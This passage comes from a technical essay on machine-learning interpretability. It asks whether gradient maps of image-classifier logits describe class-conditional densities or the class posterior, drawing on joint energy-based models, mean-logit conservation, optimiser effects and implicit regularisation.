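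The second test removes the difference in robustness, but its result is harder to interpret. A map computed from one network cannot contain information about the peculiarities of another. It can still show where the object is, and almost any accurate classifier stays accurate when background pixels are removed. The test therefore shows that the regularised networks' gradients are more concentrated on the object, but not that they explain the ordinary network's decisions more faithfully.

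### Density or smoothness

The experiment supports the density hypothesis in one respect. As predicted, networks trained towards a better implicit density had clearer maps, and the network trained away from one had the noisiest. This would be unexpected if the link between logits and densities were purely coincidental.

The gradient-norm penalty is the main difficulty for the density explanation. It contains no term that rewards a peak at the data, and given a correct posterior, its ideal result is a flat implicit density. Yet it produced better samples than score matching and similarly clear maps, and it reduced accuracy less. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that such a network models the density implicitly, but did not settle why. A simpler explanation is that both penalties suppress steep, noisy changes in the logits, and that smoother logits are enough for cleaner maps and samples. Anti-score-matching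 also fits this explanation, since a large positive trace makes the logits bend sharply around each image.

Score matching overtook the gradient-norm penalty after tuning. The best of 20 settings of λ and μ reached 85.64% on generated images, with a test accuracy of 75.37%. But the results varied erratically. Only two settings beat the gradient-norm network's 80.07%, and seven fell below the ordinary network's 59.47%. At the smallest μ, the two strongest versions of score matching reduced test accuracy to 9.08% and 34.46%. The sweep did not cover the gradient-norm penalty, so the two methods were not tuned equally.

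A comparison in the early version of the paper separates density from map quality somewhat better. Only the score-matched network gave noisy images a lower density than clean ones, and the gradient-norm network still gave higher densities to images with a lot of noise. Yet Srinivas and Fleuret described both networks' maps as closely aligned with the data. They also saw no clear difference between the maps of the ordinary and anti-score-matched networks, although the two networks' density plots differed. Map quality therefore did not closely track density quality, although the maps were judged by eye.

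Another problem is that the penalties change more than the shared shift. Test accuracy differed by up to six percentage points between the four networks, so their posteriors differed too, and the log-posterior part of the logit gradients could explain why the maps were clearer. Changing one part alone is hard, as an experiment in the early version shows. Srinivas and Fleuret fine-tuned a VGG network to concentrate its logit gradients in a corner covering 22% of the image. The corner's share of the total gradient magnitude rose to 83.85% for the logit gradients, but it was also 48.14% for the loss gradients, which shared shifts can't affect. That is more than twice what an even spread would give. The published comparison of the four CIFAR-100 networks used logit gradients. Comparing their log-posterior gradients would have shown how much of the improvement came from the posterior.

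The ordinary network matters most for the hypothesis, and its density plot is evidence against it. Noise makes a photograph less typical of real photographs, so adding noise should lower a density aligned with the data. In the ordinary network, the density rose. In the early version, Srinivas and Fleuret also plotted the ratio at different stages of training, and in later epochs smaller amounts of noise were enough to raise the density. They suggested in that version that stopping training early might account for the structure of the gradients.

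This doesn't rule out every form of alignment. In an image with thousands of pixels, random noise points almost entirely off-manifold, away from realistic images. The implicit density could be wrong in those directions and still change correctly between realistic images. But that is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis that the whole logit gradient approximates the class-conditional score. A gradient map also shows the off-manifold components.

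### Joint energy-based models

A more direct way to make the logits act as densities is to train the implicit model of p(x) by maximum likelihood. Grathwohl and colleagues called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its training objective is

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with the sign reversed. For the second, let L(x) be the logarithm of Σ_j exp(f_j(x)), the part of the logits that stands in for log p(x). Its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

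∇_θ log p(x) = ∇_θ L(x) − E_{x′ from the model}[ ∇_θ L(x′) ]

Each update raises L at a training image and lowers it at images sampled from the model's density. The two effects cancel on average once the model's samples match the data. Adding the same function to every logit would now change L and upset this balance, so the objective determines the shared shift up to a constant. If both terms of the objective reached their optimum, the logit gradient would be exactly the class-conditional score.

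The density term depends on approximate samples, which Grathwohl and colleagues drew by running 20 steps of Langevin dynamics for every update. They usually started from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, but 5% of the time they restarted from random noise. They also set the step size and the noise separately, which speeds up training but makes the sampler inexact. They multiplied the gradient by 1 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Exact sampling with that noise would multiply the gradient by 0.00005, so their gradient term was 20,000 times too large relative to the noise.

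If such a sampler ran to convergence, it would draw from a density proportional to exp(20,000 L(x)). Matching those samples to the data would make ∇L about 1/20,000 of the marginal score, while cross-entropy would leave the log-posterior gradient at its normal size. The actual factor is unknown because 20 steps are too few for convergence. But joint training with these settings is not guaranteed to combine the two gradients in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires, so a gradient map of a JEM's logit could mostly reflect its posterior.

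The learned density was also a weak signal for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. For a JEM trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the detection curve was 0.67, which means that the model assigned the CIFAR-10 image a higher density in about two-thirds of pairs with one image of each kind. An ordinary classifier's highest class probability did better on the same task, with an area of 0.93.

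### What joint training costs

Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so 20 steps make training many times slower. Grathwohl and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one GPU for a dataset of small images. Their runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. The JEM was also slightly less accurate than ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-100 it reached 72.2%, against 74.2% for the same architecture trained only to classify. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.9%, against 95.8% for a standard network, but most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Without it, the ordinary classifier reached 93.6%.

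They also tried maximising log p(x | y) directly, which seems the more natural objective for class-conditional scores, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%. Training log p(y | x) as a separate term protects the classifier from errors in the sampling, because cross-entropy needs no samples.

Later work has mostly tried to make the method practical. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the objective but changes the training procedure to improve accuracy, stability and speed. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) found that JEM training gave the sharpest energy landscape of the models it examined, and smoothed it with an optimiser that favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly. In *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* (2023), Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues traced the divergence to poor samples. Unlike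 a softmax probability, which stays between 0 and 1, the density term can grow without limit when the sampled images have much lower density than the training images. They balanced the contributions of real and sampled images and reported higher accuracy than the original JEM on both CIFAR datasets, with images of similar quality. During training, though, better images usually coincided with lower accuracy. They thought the network might be too small for both tasks.

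*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that other variants replace the sampling loop with a separately trained generator, and that researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images. Besides generation, it lists better calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and resistance to adversarial changes as benefits, but not better explanations.

### Explanations from jointly trained networks

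Grathwohl and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on explanations, although they computed no gradient maps. They started from noise and changed the image until the network gave "car" a probability above 90%. The ordinary classifier reached this probability on unstructured noise, while the JEM's images acquired recognisable parts of cars. Because they increased the probability of "car" rather than its logit, a shift shared by all the logits could not have caused the difference. Training the density also changed the posterior, at least away from real images, because both depend on the same weights.

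*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses a similar objective to train a classifier to have more plausible counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the classifier assigns to another class, and it is of little use if the altered input is implausible. The method generates counterfactuals during training and uses them in place of the model's samples, raising the target class's logit on real examples and lowering it on the counterfactuals. This does not show what the logit gradients of an ordinary classifier describe.

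Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of gradient maps in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and varied a weight α from 0 (classification alone) to 1 (density alone). They compared each network's maps for ImageNet photographs with maps of the regions that people had marked as informative for recognising the object. Agreement was highest at α = 0.3. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at α = 0, and they became less selective again above 0.3.

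Some density training therefore made the maps more like human ones, as the density hypothesis would suggest, but more of it did not keep increasing the similarity. After seeing the results, Chang Ortega and colleagues suggested that people look for features that separate one category from another, which p(y | x) captures best. If so, the human maps are closer to the posterior than to the class density, and agreement with them is a poor test of whether a gradient matches the class-conditional score.

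Networks trained with a higher α also relied more on shape when classifying images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The change in the maps may therefore reflect a change in the evidence the networks used to classify, not only a change in the part that all the logits share.

The maps also differed from ordinary logit gradients. To reduce computation, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder, but they still allotted each run four to five days on a current GPU. They computed the maps from the model's energy in that compressed space and projected them back to pixels through the autoencoder's decoder, so some of the structure in the maps could come from the decoder.

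## The case for the class posterior

According to Srinivas and Fleuret, people who use gradient maps commonly assume that the maps describe the posterior, p(y | x). The assumption is appealing because someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "dog" is asking about a decision, and the network makes that decision using the posterior it has learned. Sustek and colleagues add that in ordinary training the density p(x) is "not being optimized at all".

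Adding the same function of the input to every logit would still change the maps without changing any probability. A defender of the posterior can accept this and reply that ordinary training adds almost no such function. If the part that all the logits share stays nearly constant across inputs, the logit gradients depend almost entirely on the posterior. The whole argument does not seem to have appeared in print, but its parts have, mostly in optimisation papers unrelated to gradient maps, and a few lines of algebra connect them.

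### The mean logit

The log-probability of class i is log p_i(x) = f_i(x) − L(x), where L(x) is again the logarithm of Σ_j exp(f_j(x)). Averaging this equation over all C classes gives

(1/C) Σ_j log p_j(x) = f̄(x) − L(x)

where f̄(x) is the mean of the logits. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes L(x):

f_i(x) − f̄(x) = log p_i(x) − (1/C) Σ_j log p_j(x)

The left-hand side is the centred logit. The right-hand side contains only the network's probabilities, so two networks with the same posterior have the same centred logits and the same gradients of those logits. The full logit gradient is the gradient of the centred logit plus ∇f̄(x), the gradient of the mean logit, so only the mean logit can contain information beyond the posterior.

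This split is cleaner than the earlier one into log p_i(x) and L(x), because L(x) depends partly on the posterior. For example, in the Gaussian network with logits x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the mean logit is zero everywhere, but L(x) increases with the network's confidence. The table shows this split for the gradient of the plus logit at (2, 1) in four networks that all have the correct posterior.

| Logits for plus and minus | Centred logit gradient | Mean-logit gradient | Logit gradient |
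|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| x₁ − x₂ and its negative | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| True log-densities of the two classes | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Log-densities of round Gaussians centred on (101, 99) and (99, 101) | (1, −1) | (98, 99) | (99, 98) |

The dispute is therefore about the gradient of the mean logit. This gradient is the average of the class-conditional scores, here (−1, 0), if the logits are true log-densities, and zero if the logit gradients describe only the posterior. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on how the weights reach their final values.

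### Class weights with a constant sum

The last layer of most classifiers computes each logit as f_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is a vector of hidden features shared by all the classes, w_i is the weight vector of class i, and b_i is a constant. The mean logit is w̄·h(x) + b̄, where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of w_i and b_i over the classes. If w̄ is zero, the mean logit is the same for every input, including unrealistic ones.

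The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is p_i − 1 for the correct class and p_i for any other class. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The derivatives are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero. They always do, because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient for each class's weight vector is that class's derivative multiplied by h(x), so these gradients also sum to zero. Gradient descent moves the three weight vectors by different amounts, but it can't change their sum.

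Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) derived this for language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens, in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Earlier researchers had noticed that the tokens' vectors drift together in one direction. They attributed this to each step pulling one vector towards h(x) and pushing all the others away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk pointed out that the pushes are proportional to the predicted probabilities, so together they exactly balance the pull. The balance holds for every example, so it also holds for any randomly chosen training batch. Momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, preserves it too.

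*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the same law from a symmetry, much as physicists derive the conservation of momentum. Adding the same constant to every entry in one column of the last layer's weight matrix, which has one row per class, changes no softmax probability, so the loss has no slope in that direction. The paper also shows that under weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, the sum of the class weights falls as exp(−λt), because the cross-entropy gradients do not affect it. Here λ is the strength of the decay and t is the number of steps times the step size.

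With a step size of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 78,200 steps (200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128), λt is 3.91 and about 2% of the original sum remains. Momentum of 0.9 in its usual form makes the effective step ten times as large, which leaves about 10⁻¹⁷ of the sum. Training schedules usually reduce the step size over time, which slows the decay. If the step size were cut tenfold at the halfway point, 12% of the sum would remain without momentum, and less than a billionth with it.

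Kunin and colleagues checked the formula on VGG-16, an image classifier trained for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet. The column sums of the last layer followed the predicted exponentials almost perfectly at several strengths of weight decay, although the prediction doesn't depend on the images or the task. With very strong momentum, the sums also oscillated, as predicted. The formula treats training as continuous, and *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that discrete steps make this component decay slightly faster, but with the settings above the difference is only about 0.01% of what remains.

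Weight decay gives another reason to expect the class weight vectors to sum to zero, whatever path training takes. Subtracting their mean w̄ from each of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged and reduces the sum of the squared weights by C‖w̄‖². A network with a non-zero w̄ can therefore always lower the usual training objective, cross-entropy plus a weight penalty, so w̄ is zero at any minimum of that objective. If the last layer's weights contained the misleading shift that Lerma and Lucas built into VGG19, further training with weight decay would gradually remove it.

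This is a serious problem for the exact density hypothesis. When w̄ is zero, the logits can equal the true class log-densities, up to constants, only if the class-conditional scores average to zero at every input. That would require the geometric mean of the class densities to be the same for every image, including pure noise. Srinivas and Fleuret trained their networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the sum of the class weights couldn't have grown in their ordinary network.

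This reasoning does not cover the networks trained with extra penalties. Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty use only the logit of the correct class, so their gradients do not sum to zero over the classes. The penalties can therefore build up a mean logit that cross-entropy would never create, which makes the behaviour of the penalised networks weak evidence about what an ordinary network's logits contain.

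### Adam and the drift of the mean

Many networks, including most language models, are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. These gradients are smaller for rare tokens than for common ones, so Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens relative to the others. As a result, the updates don't sum to zero even though the gradients still do, and the mean vector moves.

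Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the drift in language models with the GPT-2 architecture. They also trained copies with Coupled Adam, a variant that restores the balance by using the same divisor for all the tokens' vectors. The table shows the length of the mean vector after training on 20 billion tokens, as a fraction of the average length of the tokens' vectors.

| Parameters | Mean vector, standard Adam | Mean vector, Coupled Adam | Test loss, standard Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
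|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 355 million | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| 760 million | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |

The two versions predict text about equally well, yet under standard Adam the shared component is nearly as long as a typical token's whole vector. It also grew with training, rising in the smallest model from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion. These models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so the drift could have come from the input side. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) credits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk with showing that the output side causes it.

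So one can't assume that the mean logit is constant in networks trained with Adam. But this doesn't help the density view much, since nothing in the mechanism ties the drift to the probability of the input. The mean logit may even be lowest for typical inputs, where a log-density should be highest. This is because early in training a network gives rare tokens too much probability, so their vectors move away from the usual hidden features, and Adam enlarges these moves.

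The drift is probably smaller in image classifiers, because it depends on differences in class frequency and benchmarks such as CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class. Weight decay, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk left out of their analysis, also pulls the mean back toward zero. But with AdamW, a common optimizer that applies weight decay as a separate step, the pull and the drift can balance at a nonzero mean.

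### Hidden features also change

The conservation law applies to the weights of the last layer, but the mean logit also depends on the hidden features, which training changes. If w̄ is not zero, the mean logit can change even while w̄ stays fixed. For example, doubling all the hidden features would double w̄·h(x) and its gradient. Where weight decay has left only 2% of w̄, the features would have to grow fiftyfold to make up for the loss. Without weight decay, w̄ keeps its random initial value, so the features have no loss to make up for.

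The chain rule shows when the hidden layers would move the mean logit. Suppose one small step of size η on a training image x′ with label y changes the hidden weights. The mean logit at another input x then changes by approximately

η w̄ᵀ K(x, x′) ( w_y − Σ_j p_j(x′) w_j )

The matrix K(x, x′) measures how much an update that changes the features at x′ also changes the features at x. The bracket is the weight vector of the correct class minus the average weight vector under the network's predictions. The whole expression is zero if w̄ is zero. At the start of training, when the weights are random and independent, w_y and the predicted average overlap with w̄ about equally, so the expression is close to zero on average if K acts on all features alike. This is not guaranteed later in training.

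In an idealised setting the mean logit at every input stays exactly constant. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, studied training in which the weights move so little that the logits are effectively linear in them. This is accurate for very wide networks. The logit of class i at any input x then changes at the rate

df_i(x)/dt = η Σ_m k(x, x_m) ( y_i(x_m) − p_i(x_m) )

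where the sum runs over the training images x_m, y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and k is a fixed measure of how strongly training on x_m affects x. The formula assumes that an error in one class's logit does not affect the logits of other classes, which Agarwala and colleagues say is true of most randomly initialised architectures in the limit of infinite width. Adding up the rates over the classes gives zero, because the labels and the probabilities both sum to one. The sum of the logits therefore never changes at any input, whether or not the input is in the training set.

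Agarwala and colleagues used this as a step in a calculation about softmax temperature and did not discuss gradient maps. But if training never changes the sum of the logits at any input, it can't change the gradient of the mean logit with respect to the input either, so everything training adds to a gradient map is a function of the posterior. With two classes and logits that start at zero, the logits stay exact opposites of each other, like x₁ − x₂ and its negative in the Gaussian example.

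Agarwala and colleagues note that the best-performing networks often leave the linear regime, and their own image classifiers performed better when training became nonlinear early. Outside that regime, the hidden features change substantially, and an error in one logit affects the others through those features. Exact conservation at every input is then guaranteed only when w̄ is zero.

### Measured sums of logits

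The closest published measurement comes from research on distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) plotted the logit sums for the CIFAR-100 training images. Their teacher was a Wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy, gradient descent with momentum, and weight decay. Its logit sums were almost zero, as the argument predicts for this kind of training.

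The students' logit sums are harder to explain. Distillation divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. As Kim and colleagues raised the temperature, the students' logit sums moved far from zero. But the distillation loss also depends only on softmax probabilities, so its derivatives with respect to the student's logits sum to zero too. The weight vectors of the student's last layer should therefore have kept a constant or shrinking sum, like the teacher's.

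Kim and colleagues attributed the shift to an extra term that distinguishes the distillation loss at high temperature from the squared difference between the two networks' logits. But that term only cancels the squared difference's pull on the mean logit, which leaves the mean free to change but doesn't move it in any direction. The hidden features could have caused the shift, since Kim and colleagues also argue that this loss lengthens them, and longer features would magnify whatever remained of w̄. Whatever the cause, the students are evidence that a loss unaffected by shared shifts does not always produce logits that sum to zero.

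The teacher's logits sum to nearly zero for every training image, which shows that the mean logit hardly varies between those images. The mean could still vary in off-manifold directions, which also affect the gradient, so even this result does not establish what the teacher's gradient maps contain. Nobody appears to have published the gradient of the mean logit in an ordinary trained image classifier, although computing it requires only one backward pass. Comparing its length with that of the centred logit gradient would show how much of a gradient map comes from the mean logit, which does not affect the posterior.

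### The density implied by a posterior

Srinivas and Fleuret's construction remains valid if the mean logit is constant. The logits still define a density, and the logit gradient is still its score. But the equation for the average log-probability now gives

log p_model(x) = −(1/C) Σ_j log p_j(x) + constant

The implicit density is thus a function of the posterior. It is lowest where all the classes are equally probable and rises as the network becomes more confident in one class, because the log probabilities of the other classes become strongly negative.

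Such a density can differ greatly from the true density of the data. In the Gaussian example, the network with logits x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ gives both classes a posterior of 0.5 at (0, 0), midway between them. At (5, 1), it gives plus a posterior of 0.9997, and its implicit density is 27 times as high as at (0, 0). But because the features are correlated, the true density is about 180 times lower at (5, 1) than at (0, 0). Both classes have 60.7% of their peak density at (0, 0), while at (5, 1) plus has only 0.67% and minus has almost none. The network's posteriors are correct at both points, but its implicit density is higher where the label is clearer.

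The tests that use logits change their meaning too. The ratio exp(f_i(x′) − f_i(x)), which compares an altered image with the original, becomes

[ p_i(x′) / G(x′) ] / [ p_i(x) / G(x) ]

where G is the geometric mean of the network's probabilities over all the classes. Pixel deletion scored by the logit would then measure how strongly the network prefers "dog" to the other labels on average. Images that people generate by raising the "dog" logit would likewise show what sets dogs apart from the other classes, and not what a typical dog photograph looks like. This assumes that the mean logit stays constant far from the training data, which a zero w̄ guarantees and a small one does not.

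### Differences between class scores

So far the argument concerns the posterior that a network happens to have. If that posterior is the true one, the log-posterior gradient of each class is its class-conditional score minus the marginal score. Subtracting the average over the classes cancels the marginal score, so

∇(f_i − f̄) = ∇ log p(x | i) − (1/C) Σ_j ∇ log p(x | j)

For a perfect classifier, the centred gradient of a class's logit is that class's score minus the unweighted average of all the class scores. At (2, 1), the score of plus is (0, −1) and the score of minus is (−2, 1). Their average is (−1, 0), so the centred gradient for plus is (1, −1), as in the table.

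The centred logit gradient contains information about the class densities, but only about how they differ. Recognisable dog features in a gradient map are therefore compatible with both views.

The two-class version of this result has a practical use in generative adversarial networks. There a discriminator learns to tell real images from those of a generator, and the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, write the optimal discriminator as D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)), where p_gen is the density of generated images. Its logit is log D(x) − log(1 − D(x)), and the gradient of this logit is

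∇ log p_data(x) − ∇ log p_gen(x)

A discriminator of this kind has only one logit, which equals the log-odds. It has no second logit with which to share a shift, so its gradient must describe the posterior. If the generator becomes perfect, the densities of real and generated images coincide and the gradient is zero everywhere. The gradient then contains no information about the score of real images, which is not zero.

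*Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classifier, trained to distinguish matching pairs of an output x and a condition y from randomly shuffled pairs. The gradient of its optimal logit with respect to x is ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x). If y is a class label, this is the gradient of the log-posterior, by Bayes' rule. Yu and colleagues chose the method because it gives the difference between the two scores without a separate model for each. The method could not do this if a classifier's logit gradient were the class-conditional score alone.

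### When the learned posterior is not the true one

The difference-of-scores result requires the class densities to overlap. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the two classes lie on parallel lines in the plane. Each class's true posterior is 1 on its own line and 0 on the other, however close the lines are. Neither class has a density in the plane, so their scores do not exist, and no amount of data determines how a classifier's logit should change between the lines. Yu and colleagues solve the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs, which spreads both classes over the whole plane.

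Peng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with images. They trained a generator with a discriminator that saw real and generated images at random levels of added noise, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The distance was 2.43 with all noise levels and 2.31 without the noisiest fifth, but training failed without the noisiest three tenths. They attribute the failure to real and generated images hardly overlapping at low noise, so that the discriminator fits trivial artefacts instead of the difference of scores. Low noise was still necessary, since leaving out the cleanest three tenths raised the distance to 9.98.

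Ordinary image classifiers are given photographs with no added noise, and most of their classes overlap very little. A photograph of a dog is almost never a plausible photograph of a lorry. For such pairs, the true log-ratio of the densities may be enormous or undefined, and the gradient a network learns depends largely on how its architecture and training make it interpolate between the classes. The centred logit gradient still describes the network's own posterior, as the posterior view holds, but it need not describe the true differences between the classes.

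Having many classes adds a further complication, because centring gives every class the same weight, however improbable it is. For example, suppose three equally frequent classes have a single feature x, which is Gaussian with variance 1 in each class and has mean 0 for dogs, 1 for wolves and −10 for lorries. At x = 0.5, dogs and wolves each have a posterior of 0.5, and lorries have a posterior of less than 10⁻²⁴. Increasing x makes "wolf" more probable and "dog" less probable, and the gradient of the log-posterior for "dog" is −0.5.

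The centred logit gradient for "dog" has the opposite sign to the gradient of the probability of "dog". The score of a class with mean μ is μ − x, so the dog score minus the average score is 0 − (0 + 1 − 10)/3 = 3. Increasing x moves the input away from the lorries, which raises the "dog" logit relative to the average of the three logits, even though it lowers the probability of "dog". A map of this gradient depends only on the posterior, but it would still mislead someone who wanted to know what makes the image a dog rather than a wolf.

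Cross-entropy also barely constrains such remote probabilities. Suppose a network gave "lorry" a constant probability of 10⁻¹² around x = 0.5 and divided the rest correctly between dogs and wolves. Its loss there would be almost the same as the perfect classifier's, but its centred logit gradient for "dog" would be −0.5 instead of 3. In a network with 1000 classes, the average log-probability consists mostly of terms like the one for "lorry". The centred logits are an exact function of the network's posterior, but they depend heavily on the probabilities that training constrains least.

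## What ordinary training leaves in the gradients

Cross-entropy alone can't explain why a network's logit gradients would resemble the distribution of its training images. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the cause might be a hidden penalty on the gradient norm in stochastic gradient descent. In their experiments, an explicit penalty had produced clearer gradient maps, so a hidden one could explain why ordinary networks have structured maps. They noted that Barrett and Dherin (2020) had independently derived a similar penalty in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

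### The hidden penalty in gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the weights θ in steps of −h∇_θE(θ), where E is the training loss and h is the step size. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a smooth curve that always runs straight down the loss surface. A finite step ignores how the slope changes along the way, so it ends slightly off that curve. Barrett and Dherin showed that, to a first approximation, the steps follow the smooth curve of a modified loss instead:

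Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4) ‖∇_θE(θ)‖²

For example, suppose a single weight θ starts at 1, with loss ½θ² and a step size of 0.1. One step moves it to 0.9. Continuous gradient descent for the same time moves it to 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss, 0.525θ².

The extra term penalises steep parts of the loss surface. It is zero wherever the loss gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. But a large network has many such minima, and the penalty can affect which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrated this with a model that outputs abx, where a and b are its two weights. All pairs with the right product fit the data equally well, and larger steps led to pairs with a smaller norm.

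Their proof covers training on the full dataset at moderate step sizes. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, a 2023 analysis, gives the corresponding penalty for a single step on a random batch, with that batch's loss in place of E. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), however, Adam's finite steps typically hinder the reduction of the loss gradient, measured with a different norm. So the conjecture can't explain structured maps in general unless something else produces them in networks trained with Adam.

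### From weight gradients to input gradients

A more basic gap is that the hidden penalty concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while a map shows the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. The two are related through the first layer. Suppose that this layer is fully connected and computes z = W₁x, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. For a single example, the chain rule gives

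∇_{W₁}E = δxᵀ and ∇_xE = W₁ᵀδ

The length of the weight gradient is ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the input gradient is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖ long, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Therefore

‖∇_xE‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) ‖∇_{W₁}E‖

Ma and Ying (2021) derived this bound for a network's output in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, and the same argument works for its loss. In the Gaussian network with logits 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0, the loss on a plus example at (2, 1) has a weight gradient of length 0.377 and an input gradient of length 0.337, which is below the bound of 0.477. The bound does not carry over directly to convolutional layers, because they use the same weights at many positions and the contributions from different positions can cancel in the weight gradient.

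Contributions from different examples can also cancel. The Gaussian network's posterior is correct, so its weight gradient averages to zero over all the data and the full-dataset penalty is zero, even though the loss has a non-zero input gradient at (2, 1). Smaller batches allow less cancellation. In experiments with a fully connected network and a VGG-11, Ma and Ying found that the input and weight gradients of the networks' outputs rose and fell together, and that large steps and small batches tended to make both small.

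A shift shared by all the logits changes neither the loss nor its gradients, so a penalty on the loss could not constrain it even if the link between weights and inputs were perfect. In all four Gaussian networks with the correct posterior, the input gradient of the loss at (2, 1) has length 0.337, but the logit gradients for plus have lengths of 2.83, 1.41, 1 and 139. Srinivas and Fleuret's explicit penalty would distinguish between these networks because it measures the logit gradient itself.

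Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, connected the hidden penalty to the logits more directly. Let ε_i be the predicted probability of class i minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For one example, the squared length of the loss gradient is

Σ_i ε_i² ‖∇_θ f_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} ε_i ε_j ∇_θ f_i · ∇_θ f_j

The first sum penalises the weight gradient of each logit, and under certain conditions on the layers this also keeps the input gradients small. But Dherin and colleagues note that this argument only works if the remaining terms are small or positive. For a component that all the logits share, the second sum is negative and cancels the first exactly. If the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for instance, a shared component adds 0.14 times its squared length to the first sum and subtracts the same amount from the second.

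In their experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger steps and smaller batches led to smaller logit gradients. Their measure is the sum of the squared gradients of all the logits, which equals the same sum for the centred logits plus C times the squared gradient of the mean logit. The total would therefore fall even if only the centred part shrank, and a change in that part is a change in the posterior.

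Even if the hidden penalty affected the mean logit, it would not support the view that logit gradients track the class-conditional density, because a gradient-norm penalty favours the gradient of the log-posterior over the class-conditional score.

### Weights made of training images

A linear classifier shows how gradients can acquire the structure of the data without any density model. Its logits are f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, so the gradient map for class i is the weight vector w_i, whatever the input. One training image x_m changes this vector by a multiple of

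( y_i(x_m) − p_i(x_m) ) x_m

where y_i is the label for class i and p_i the predicted probability. Every update is thus a copy of a training image, scaled by the classifier's error. After any number of steps, w_i is its initial value plus a weighted sum of training images. With weight decay of strength ρ, the initial value fades, and once the weights stop changing,

w_i = (1/ρM) Σ_m ( y_i(x_m) − p_i(x_m) ) x_m

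where M is the number of training images. The map for "dog" is then a sum of dog photographs minus a sum of other photographs, in which the images that the classifier gets most wrong count most. Recognisable dog shapes could easily appear in it. But the errors for each image sum to zero over the classes, so the maps of all the classes also sum to zero. They show what distinguishes the classes, as the posterior view would predict.

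In the example with two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Its first update to the weights for plus is proportional to the difference between the class means, (2, 0). The second feature gets no weight from this update because its mean is the same in both classes. But it carries the first feature's noise, so the classifier's errors become correlated with it, and later updates turn the weights towards (1, −1), the centred logit gradient of the optimal classifier.

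Sums of training images cannot point in every direction. Suppose the two features are always equal in the training data, so every input lies on the line x₁ = x₂. Each update is then a multiple of (1, 1). A weight vector that starts at (0.4, −0.4) might end at (1.4, 0.6), while one that starts at (−0.4, 0.4) would end at (0.6, 1.4). Both give the same logit for every input on the line, yet the first feature appears more than twice as important as the second in one map, and the reverse is true in the other. The part of the weights at right angles to the line, (0.4, −0.4) or its negative, is left over from the random initial values. A realistic density would decrease on both sides of the line, but a linear classifier learns nothing about this from inputs on the line alone.

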